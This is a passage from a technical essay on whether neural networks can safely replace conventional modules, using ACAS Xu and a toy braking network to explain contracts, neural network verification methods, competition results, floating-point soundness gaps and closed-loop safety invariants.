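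*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses an envelope of this kind as a contract for networks. If the envelope allows every advisory that a network can issue, the network refines the envelope, and the envelope's safety proof applies to the network.

A controller that conforms to the table may still violate the envelope, even though the table leaves less choice. Jeannin and colleagues compared an early version of the vertical table with their envelope in 648 billion states. Depending on the assumed pilot behaviour, they found between 32 million and 899 million states where the table's advisory violated even the looser version of the envelope although another advisory would have met it. A perfect copy of that table would therefore fail against the envelope, while a network that departed from the table in just those states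 could pass.

### Ten properties as the contract

The least demanding candidate is a list of properties the module must satisfy. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten such properties to test their verification algorithm on the 45 networks. Each property gives a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, which act as a precondition and a postcondition. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, later checked the same properties on the operational decision tables, one for each previous advisory.

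| | Situation | Requirement | Networks (Katz and colleagues) | Tables (Boniol and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Cost of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Held on 41, undecided on 4 | Fails after clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst option | Held on 1, failed on 35 | Fails after clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
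| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 tested | Holds |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, same heading, slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 tested | Holds |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on 1 | Fails after weak right, strong right |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 | Holds |
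| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided on 1 | Fails after weak left, weak right |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Failed on 1 | Holds |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Held on 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 | Holds |

Outside the listed regions, a module may do anything, and some of the regions are tiny. Property 3 applies only at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, when the intruder is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft are flying at close to top speed. This region is about one part in 40 million of the operating range, calculated by multiplying the shares of the five input ranges that it covers.

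A module could satisfy all ten properties with a few hand-written rules. It could return "strong right" wherever properties 3, 4 and 5 apply, "strong left" where property 9 applies and "clear of conflict" everywhere else, with its costs set to match. It would still do nothing about an intruder 1,000 feet ahead on a collision course.

The real networks are far better than that, but they also allow some near collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated the networks together with the motion of both aircraft, assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path.

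Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues reported on, and they later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. When property 8 failed, they found that the network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain the network. In effect they gave up one requirement and enforced the other, which suggests that they did not regard the list of properties as the final authority.

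The tables' failures support the same conclusion, though some are weaker evidence than others. Katz and colleagues wrote properties 5 and 7 for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table satisfies both in those cases. Properties 1 and 2 concern costs, but Boniol and colleagues checked a version of the tables that holds only advisories, so the results for these properties depend on how they restated them. However, they report that every counterexample they found was a genuine violation in the original tables. They ask, without answering, whether the truth about the system lies in the tables or in the operational requirements.

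The list is still used to test verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Solving all 186 tasks shows that a tool is capable, but it does not show that the ten properties are an adequate contract for a collision avoidance module.

Engineers can also derive a list from the network after training. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) did this for ACAS Xu and proved 177 input regions safe, 125 of them against every wrong advisory and the rest against particular ones. Such contracts help engineers analyse the whole system, but they can't replace the old module's contract in a subtype check because they record what the new module does, not what the rest of the system depended on.

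### How far the networks agree with the table

Boniol and colleagues also tested the networks against the strictest contract. They took five of the 45 networks, the first for each previous advisory. They split the states in each table into those where the table gives "clear of conflict" and those where it gives a turn, then compared the network's advisory with the table's in every state of each group.

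| Network | Agreement where the table gives no manoeuvre | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single average would hide the figures in the second column, because "clear of conflict" covers a large part of the state space. Boniol and colleagues do not give the exact share. If it were 95%, Network 1 would agree with the table in 0.95 × 97.76 + 0.05 × 57.44 = 95.7% of all states. That is only 0.7 percentage points more than a module that always returned "clear of conflict", which would never prevent a collision.

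The turn figures are much lower than the 90 to 94% agreement that Julian and colleagues reported, but they tested the single large network against a different table. Their table had 120 million states, while the tables in the 2026 comparison have about 90 million each, or 450 million in total. The newer tables also have ten values of τ, and the networks were built for nine, so Boniol and colleagues probably used a later edition of the tables than the one the networks were trained on. They don't say whether they tested each network only on the value of τ it covers. If they didn't, some of the disagreement comes from testing networks on values they don't cover. They also don't distinguish a weak left turn in place of a strong one from a turn in the wrong direction.

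These doubts make it less clear how inaccurate the networks are, but the networks fail the table contract either way, because it requires 100% accuracy and even the older figures are lower. One remedy is to keep the table's entries for the states where the network errs and use the network for the rest.

### An exact alternative to the networks

Boniol and colleagues shrank the tables without introducing errors. They write each state as 30 bits and turn the table into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about those bits that ends in an advisory. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

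The five diagrams are between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes each, about 12 megabytes in all, compared with 944 megabytes for each table. The total is more than the networks need but far below the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues aimed for. Boniol and colleagues compared the generated code with every table entry and found no differences. The code was also faster than the networks on average, taking 7 microseconds against 514 on one small embedded board.

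If the contract is the table's advisory in each grid state, the diagrams are a behavioural subtype and there is no longer a good reason to use a network. The network was originally meant to save memory, and the diagrams do that without approximation. If the contract includes the costs, the diagrams are not a subtype, because they leave the costs out. Without the costs, they can't handle several intruders at once, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the costs would make the diagrams much larger.

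A network might still be worth having because it chooses better advisories than the table. But anyone who argues this can't use the table as the contract, because any advisory that differs from the table's would violate it, even a better one. They would need an envelope or a list of requirements that defines "better".

### Modules without a precise specification

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its table gives an answer for every grid state. A module that recognises runways in camera images has no such table. Its contract might require it to return "true" exactly when the image shows a runway, but nobody can define "shows a runway" in terms of pixel values. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this a grounding problem, because a formal language needs a vocabulary and an array of pixels does not provide one.

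The precondition is no easier to state, because it would have to describe the set of images the camera can produce. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that most verification research avoids this by proving properties that need no such description. Examples are that the output stays within a range, or that it does not change when the input changes very slightly, but a module that answered "runway" to every image would satisfy both.

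Kästner holds that the reason to use machine learning is the lack of a specification, as in the transcription example. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls it a virtue of neural networks that they need no explicit specification. That may well be a virtue for whoever trains the network, but the person who has to approve the replacement has no contract to check it against, only its accuracy on labelled examples.

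Sanjit Seshia and colleagues are more optimistic in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They survey properties that engineers can state formally without defining the whole task. Some of these are requirements on the complete system, from which engineers can derive requirements for the network.

The crosswind example of Daggitt and colleagues, where the safety proof relies on a limit to the position sensor's error, shows what such a partial specification could look like. If a camera and a network replaced that sensor, the contract would be:

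|estimated position − true position| ≤ 0.25

This is short and exact, and it is all that the proof needs from the sensor. So Kästner's point does not rule out a useful contract, even for a task that nobody can define in pixels. But the network receives only the image, not the true position, so proving the contract requires both the weights and a model of which images the camera produces at each position.

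Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose using a simulator to link pixels to the things they show, since a simulator generates each image from a known scene. A proof can then cover every image the simulator could generate, including untested ones. It would not cover a real image that the simulator cannot generate, such as one with an unusual reflection on a wet runway.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replaces the missing definition with a second network. To require that a car slows down at stop signs, engineers train a network g to recognise stop signs, then verify that the driving network commands "decelerate" whenever g detects one. This makes the requirement precise enough to check, but it covers only what g recognises as a stop sign. If g misses a stop sign with a sticker on it, the driving network may fail to slow down and still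 conform. The paper suggests that regulators could publish reference networks, which would at least give everyone the same contract to check against.

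## Proving that a neural network meets the postcondition

Once the contract is exact, someone has to prove that the network satisfies it for every legal input. This can be done by hand for the braking network g, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights, so its proof needs software. Neural network verification means computing a proof that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a region, or finding an input for which they don't.

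### The contract as a query

The relaxed postcondition rule makes a claim about all legal inputs. A verification tool, or verifier, searches for an exception:

Is there an input that satisfies the old precondition and for which the network's output violates the old postcondition?

If no such input exists, the network conforms to the contract. If the verifier finds one, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that single input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write such properties as

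x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

and note that programmers would call the left side a precondition and the right side a postcondition. An engineer can therefore give the old module's contract to a verifier almost unchanged, as long as the network's inputs are the quantities that the contract mentions.

Many tools report "satisfiable" if some input violates the property, which means the network has failed, and "unsatisfiable" if no such input exists, which means the property holds.

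The braking contract leads to two searches:

- a gap with 0 ≤ d ≤ 20 and b < 0.5
- a gap with 0 ≤ d ≤ 100 and either b < 0 or b > 1

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to show that a search must come up empty is to push a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For each unit, the verifier computes the smallest and largest value that the unit could take, then uses these bounds to compute the bounds for the next layer. The braking network again is

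g(d) = 1 − 0.02·ReLU(d) + 0.03·ReLU(d − 50)

For gaps from 0 to 20 metres, ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 20. The other unit's input lies between −50 and −30, so its output is 0. The command therefore lies between 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and 1. This rules out b < 0.5 for all infinitely many gaps in the range, which completes the first search.

Over the range from 0 to 100 metres, ReLU(d) lies between 0 and 100, and ReLU(d − 50) between 0 and 50. This gives a lower bound on the command of 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 + 1.5 = 2.5. The contract requires a command between 0 and 1, so these bounds don't prove that the network meets it. They don't prove that the network violates it either, because no gap produces these extremes. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, although both receive the same d. The lower bound, for example, combines ReLU(d) = 100, which requires a gap of 100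 metres, with ReLU(d − 50) = 0, which requires a gap of at most 50.

Splitting the range at 50 metres helps. From 0 to 50 metres, the second unit returns 0 throughout, and the command lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 1, as required. From 50 to 100 metres, plain intervals give −1 to 1.5, which is still too wide. But both units now receive only numbers that are zero or positive, so each passes its input on unchanged and the formula simplifies:

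g(d) = 1 − 0.02d + 0.03(d − 50) = 0.01d − 0.5

This rises from 0 at 50 metres to 0.5 at 100 metres. The second search is also complete, and g meets the postcondition for every legal gap.

The simplification was necessary. On a short range from 50 to 50 + w metres, plain intervals give a lower bound of −0.02w, which is below zero however small w is. Cutting the range into smaller pieces would never complete the proof alone, because the true minimum lies exactly on the limit.

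### Linear bounds

Modern verifiers track how each unit depends on the input. They bound each ReLU whose state is uncertain with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below, and carry the resulting formulas through the network.

In the braking network, ReLU(d) equals d for every legal gap. Only r = ReLU(d − 50) is uncertain, since its input ranges from −50 to 50. The graph of r bends at d = 50, and the straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it:

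r ≤ 0.5d

Substituting this gives b ≤ 1 − 0.02d + 0.015d = 1 − 0.005d, which is at most 1. For the lower bound, any line through the bend with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph:

r ≥ α(d − 50)

The choice of slope matters. With α = 0, the command could be as low as −1, and with α = 1 as low as −0.5. With α = 2/3, the terms in d cancel:

b ≥ 1 − 0.02d + 0.02(d − 50) = 0

So linear bounds prove 0 ≤ b ≤ 1 over the whole legal range without splitting. A verifier finds good slopes by numerical optimisation. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, optimises the slopes for all layers together on a graphics processor (GPU).

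The result is unusually neat because g has only one uncertain unit. In a network with many layers, each pair of lines leaves a gap, and these gaps can add up from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to prove the postcondition.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, a verifier divides the problem into cases and tries again. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input on, or inactive, and returns 0. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But Swisa and Katz (2025) point out in *Learning to Split* that N ReLUs have up to 2^N combinations of states. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

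Branch and bound avoids most of these combinations:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they exclude every violation, this case is finished.
2. If not, pick an uncertain ReLU and create two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.
3. Recompute the bounds in each case. The extra assumption often settles the state of other units as well.
4. Repeat until the bounds have excluded violations in every case, or a case yields a counterexample.

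Swisa and Katz illustrate the choice in step 2 with a small network. The network has inputs x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, and its output is

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The query is whether y can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier starts with the unit ReLU(2x₁), it can discard the inactive case. There, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is also at most 0, both units are inactive, and y is 0. If it starts with ReLU(x₁ − x₂), it can discard neither case, because both contain inputs that make y −0.5 or less: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = −1 in the active case, and x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.7 gives y = −0.6 in the inactive case. The inactive case also leaves two possibilities for the other unit, active or inactive.

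Verifiers usually choose the next unit by a fixed rule of thumb. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a network to make the choice. On ACAS Xu queries, it cut the average verification time by 6% to 56%, depending on the setting and the rule they compared it with.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, as in the hand calculation. For the braking network, this gives the same cases as splitting the uncertain ReLU, because that ReLU changes state at exactly 50 metres. The two methods differ for larger networks. The verifier PyRAT, for example, splits inputs when the network is small and ReLUs when it is large.

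### Reluplex

Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced with their ten ACAS Xu properties, postpones splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value. When a value lies outside its bounds, simplex moves it back inside and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold.

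A ReLU is not a linear equation, so Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation and corrects them later. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two units and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

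1. All variables start at 0. The output y is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the outgoing variable of the first unit to 0.5.
2. All values are now within their bounds, but the first unit receives 0 and returns 0.5, which no ReLU would do. Reluplex raises its incoming variable to 0.5.
3. That variable must equal x, so x becomes 0.5, and the incoming variable of the second unit becomes −0.5.
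4. The second unit returns 0, which is correct for −0.5. Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 answers the query.

Reluplex found this answer without splitting, but a proof usually takes some splits. If the query is for a legal gap with b < 0 in the braking network, no repair can succeed. After five attempts to repair the same unit, Reluplex splits it into two cases. In the inactive case, d is at most 50 and b = 1 − 0.02d. In the active case, d is at least 50 and b = 0.01d − 0.5. Simplex finds that neither formula can go below zero in its range, which proves that no legal gap gives b < 0.

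Reluplex is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines a logical search through cases with a specialised algorithm for arithmetic. Earlier general-purpose SMT solvers had no built-in support for ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solved none and the other two solved two each, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. On the ten properties, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the units before the tightened bounds fixed all the others.

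### Soundness, completeness and worst cases

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. For someone judging a replacement, unsoundness is more dangerous than incompleteness because an unsound verifier may report that a network meets the contract when it doesn't. An incomplete verifier only leaves some true properties unproved.

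Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the inconclusive result of −1 to 2.5 showed. Reluplex is sound and complete when it uses exact arithmetic, though it may take too long to be useful. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, is unsound by design. It estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the estimated range contains no violation.

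Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in the same class as many famous search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. One half of the proof is simple: a counterexample is easy to check, because it takes only one run of the network. For the other half, they translate a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for values of 0 or 1 that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "p or q or r". One ReLU is enough for a clause:

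1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up the results for all clauses. If another part of the network rules out fractional inputs, the sum can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles fast.

This result concerns the worst case, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 networks that the organisers built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

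### Neighbourhoods and whole regions

Much of the research on verification concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance δ. For an image classifier, this means slight changes in brightness don't change the label.

Local robustness can't replace a contract, because a module that gives every input the same answer is also locally robust. An engineer also can't require robustness everywhere, because a collision avoidance module has to switch from one advisory to another at some boundary, and nearby inputs on opposite sides of it get different answers. A contract's requirement applies to every input that satisfies the precondition, however far that input is from any checked example.

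Larger regions take much longer to verify. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for robustness around five inputs at several distances. At the slowest of the five, the proof took:

| Distance δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in distance made the proof about 2,400 times slower, but covering a whole region with small neighbourhoods would still take longer than using large ones. If each of the five inputs ranges over an interval of length 1, boxes that extend 0.01 in each direction from their centre are 0.02 wide, so 50⁵, or about 310 million, are needed to fill the region. At 6 seconds each, they would take 59 years to check. Boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction each take far longer, but only 3,125 are needed, and the total falls to about 17 months. This helps explain why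 branch and bound starts with the entire region and splits only where the bounds are too loose.

Some contracts compare two runs of the network. For example, an engineer can restate the limit on how quickly a brake command may change as "gaps that differ by at most 5 metres produce commands that differ by at most 0.1". To prove such a property, the verifier has to search two linked copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove a property of this kind only for small networks. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the competition's file format, lets engineers write such properties directly.

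### Results from the 2026 competition

The yearly competition best shows what verifiers can do. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property for 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

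The overall rate combines very different tasks. This selection shows the winner's results:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Region covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Whole input square | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Regions in the ten properties | 186 of 186 |
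| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex took almost three hours per network on average to prove property 1 for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, including those four, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

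The number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The winner handled VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but did not solve 77 of the 200 tasks on two vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. These transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The lattice networks are also large, but they have only two inputs and a special structure in which many weights are zero.

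The number of inputs matters more for a contract. In the table, the proofs that cover a whole input space are all for networks with at most six inputs. The image networks have thousands of inputs, and their proofs cover only small changes to one picture. Most other groups in the competition, including ACAS Xu, cover only part of the input space, as the safety certificate tasks' designers note. The PX4 drone controller falls between these groups with 15 inputs, though at a little over 3,100 weights it is as small as the certificate networks. Halving the range of each input once would produce 64 boxes for a network with six inputs and 32,768 for the drone controller. The chance of a proof for the controller's whole input space depends on how often the verifier has to split, which can't be determined from the competition results.

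The solved rates also don't predict how a new network would fare, because the designers chose the tasks to be informative. For the CIFAR-100 group, they removed images that a basic method could handle. Another group of 60 tasks deliberately included some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and the winner solved 38 of them.

A reported proof can also be wrong because verifiers have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, far more than any other. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers had removed the images for which they could find one, so these tasks are badly suited to exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other groups of tasks. An engineer with a safety-critical controller would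 do well to run two independent verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Real numbers and deployed code

The proofs for the braking network treat every quantity as a real number. A processor stores each number with limited digits, usually in floating point, and rounds the result of each operation. The network that runs on the aircraft or car therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

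Even the toy network can break its contract this way. In real arithmetic, g(50) is exactly 0, so the proof of b ≥ 0 leaves no margin for rounding error. Suppose a processor uses the common 64-bit format and evaluates the formula from left to right. The next number it can store after 50 is 50 + 2⁻⁴⁷, about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ larger. For this gap, 1 − 0.02d comes out as −2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the last term adds 2.13 × 10⁻¹⁶. The command is therefore about −9 × 10⁻¹⁸, which violates b ≥ 0. If the program adds the last term to 1 before subtracting 0.02d, the result is exactly 0 and the contract holds.

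Such a tiny negative command would not affect the brakes, though it might matter to a module that treats negative commands as a fault. Clipping the output at 0 prevents negative commands, because the clip only compares two numbers and doesn't round. Rounding error does not threaten the requirement for gaps up to 20 metres, where the smallest command is 0.6 and the margin of 0.1 is far larger than the error.

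Rounding can also break a general property of a function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, an alternative to ReLU that computes x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that the 32-bit version can decrease, returning 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for 15.0000029.

Rounding affects the verifier's own calculations too. Reluplex uses floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques for finding inputs that refute the results of two verifiers. In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy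 the precondition exactly. If its output violates the postcondition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not close the gap, since the deployed network would still round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated this in *No Soundness in the Real World* with a classifier for handwritten digits. They added units that compute sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 is lost in rounding. This difference switched the network's behaviour, so its accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. In other versions, the order of additions triggered the switch. One had an accuracy of 0.11% when a GPU processed images one at a time, and 98.11% when the same GPU processed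 them in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed the switch based on number format.

These networks were sabotaged, so they are weak evidence of how often rounding causes trouble by accident. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both ordinary and deliberately altered networks, using a certifier that computes exactly and has been formally proved correct. He found false certificates of robustness for three ordinary image classifiers, but only for changes to the image of at most about two millionths, far too small to matter. He found none at the distances people normally use. He then altered one network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two changes practically cancel out. In 32-bit arithmetic,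 the large numbers magnified the rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false, although the network's accuracy had hardly changed.

To fix this, Murray calculates how large the rounding error can get. The original certifier approves an input if the network's top score exceeds every other score by more than L·ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change and L bounds how fast that gap can shrink. Murray's version requires a larger gap, to allow for the largest possible rounding error anywhere in the neighbourhood. He checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, and his certifier takes milliseconds per input. It covers only neighbourhoods, but the same idea works for a contract. If the verifier proves that b is at least 0.5 + m, and the rounding error never exceeds m, the deployed network returns at least 0.5.

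Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the number format and the order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow them exactly. That is difficult on a GPU, which may change the order from one run to the next. It should be easier for a small controller that processes one input at a time on a microcontroller, as long as nobody changes the compiler settings after the proof.

A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself, using tools that already handle floating-point arithmetic in ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%, and could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, engineers will usually have to verify the real-number model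 with a margin and bound the rounding error separately.

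## From a passed check to a guarantee for the whole system

When a verifier proves that a network meets the old module's postcondition for every legal input, the proof covers only that component. The designers of the other components want to know which of their own conclusions still hold.

### What a substitution preserves

Leavens and Naumann use the term "supertype abstraction" for reasoning about a call from its contract alone. Someone reasoning this way checks before the call that the precondition holds. They then discard whatever they knew about data the call may change, and assume only the postcondition afterwards.

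Suppose a program adds 9 to a set of three integers. The contract guarantees that the set then contains 9 and has not shrunk. The programmer may conclude that the set has at least three elements, but not that it has four. Leavens and Naumann describe an implementation that stores only the two ends of an interval. With this implementation, adding 9 to the set 3, 4, 5 produces all seven integers from 3 to 9, which is odd behaviour for a set but satisfies the contract.

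Leavens and Naumann proved in 2015 that the routine is reliable exactly when every replacement is a behavioural subtype. Behavioural subtyping is necessary because, if a replacement broke the contract for a single legal input, a program that made that call could rely on the postcondition, and its proof would have a false conclusion.

The theorem requires that at least one implementation can satisfy the specifications. The braking contract with a limit of 0.1 on each change of command failed this condition, because no module could obey it when another car cut in. If no module satisfies a contract, then any claim about every module that satisfies it is true, including the claim that the car never crashes. The theorem also covers only sequential programs, which execute one instruction after another. The car keeps moving while the software computes, so a claim about the car needs a further argument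 about the physics.

Substitution is therefore guaranteed to preserve only what the designers proved from the specification. Leavens and Naumann point out that if a specification is too weak, some facts about the running program are true but impossible to prove from it.

### A crash that the contract permits

The braking contract is too weak in this sense. Suppose full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second each second. A car closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second then needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, even with full braking, but the contract requires no braking until the gap is 20 metres.

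Braking with command b over a short distance reduces the square of the car's speed by 10·b times that distance, so the total reduction is 10 times the area under the graph of b against the gap. For the hand-written h, this area is a triangle 50 metres wide and 1 high, which has area 25. The square of the speed therefore falls by 250, from 400 to 150, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The network g also brakes when the gap is between 100 and 50 metres, which adds an area of 12.5.

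| Module, starting from a gap of 100 m | Reduction in speed² | Impact speed when approaching at 20 m/s | Highest approach speed without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written h | 250 | 12.2 m/s | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned g | 375 | 5.0 m/s | 19.4 m/s |
| Least braking the contract allows | 100 | 17.3 m/s | 10.0 m/s |

Both h and g conform to the contract, and both crash at 20 metres per second. A designer arguing from the contract alone would have had to allow for the module in the last row, which returns 0.5 within 20 metres and 0 elsewhere. The designer would therefore have included a speed limit of 10 metres per second, and the argument would cover every conforming replacement. Testing the car with h at 15 metres per second would have shown that it stops in time, but this result would not carry over to every conforming module. With the module in the last row, the car would hit the obstacle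 at 11 metres per second.

### Contracts that rely on each other

To prevent the crash, the controller's contract must account for speed and follow from an argument about the whole loop. That argument treats the physical system (the plant) as a second component with its own contract. People usually call the precondition an assumption here, and the postcondition a guarantee. In these terms, the precondition rule and the relaxed postcondition rule require a new component to assume no more than the old one, and to guarantee no less wherever the old assumption holds. Leavens and Naumann prove a general version for methods that change stored data.

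In a closed loop, the controller's guarantee and the plant's guarantee depend on each other. The controller is guaranteed to issue a suitable command if the car is in a manageable state, and the plant is guaranteed to keep the car in a manageable state if the command is suitable. Using each guarantee to justify the other looks circular, and in some cases it is.

Two drones fly side by side, each with a contract that it holds its altitude as long as the other does. These contracts allow both drones to dive at the same moment, because the assumption of each contract is then false. Making each contract depend on the previous second rules this out. Each drone must then hold its altitude during the next second if the other held its altitude during the last one. If both start out level, they are level in the first second, therefore also in the second, and so on.

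In a control loop, the command at step n depends on the state at step n, and the state at step n + 1 depends on that command. Mutual reliance is therefore sound if the first state is manageable and each promise depends only on what has already happened.

What counts as "manageable" has to be an inductive invariant, a set that no permitted step leaves, and for a safety proof it must contain no unsafe state. The obvious candidate, "the gap is greater than zero", fails. A car 1 metre from an obstacle at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no command can keep it in that set. A better candidate is "the gap is longer than the distance the car needs to stop":

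d > c²/(2B)

Here d is the gap, c is the closing speed, and B is the deceleration at full braking. If the car brakes fully for t seconds, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by ct − Bt²/2. The difference between them stays constant, so full braking never takes the car out of the set.

### A cruise-control condition

Teuber and colleagues use this kind of invariant in their main example, an adaptive cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. The controller may take up to T seconds between decisions. Their control envelope always permits full braking. It permits coasting, with neither braking nor acceleration, if the car will still have room to stop after T seconds. Coasting uses up cT metres and leaves the closing speed unchanged, so the condition is

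d − cT > c²/(2B)

With T = 0.5 seconds, c = 20 metres per second and B = 5, the car covers 10 metres before the next decision and then needs 40 metres to stop. It may therefore coast only when it has more than 50 metres left.

For milder braking, the envelope applies the same test to the gap and the speed that the car will have after T seconds. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, this gives:

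| Gap | 52 m | 48 m | 45 m | 41 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest permitted command | 0 | about 0.19 | about 0.48 | about 0.89 |
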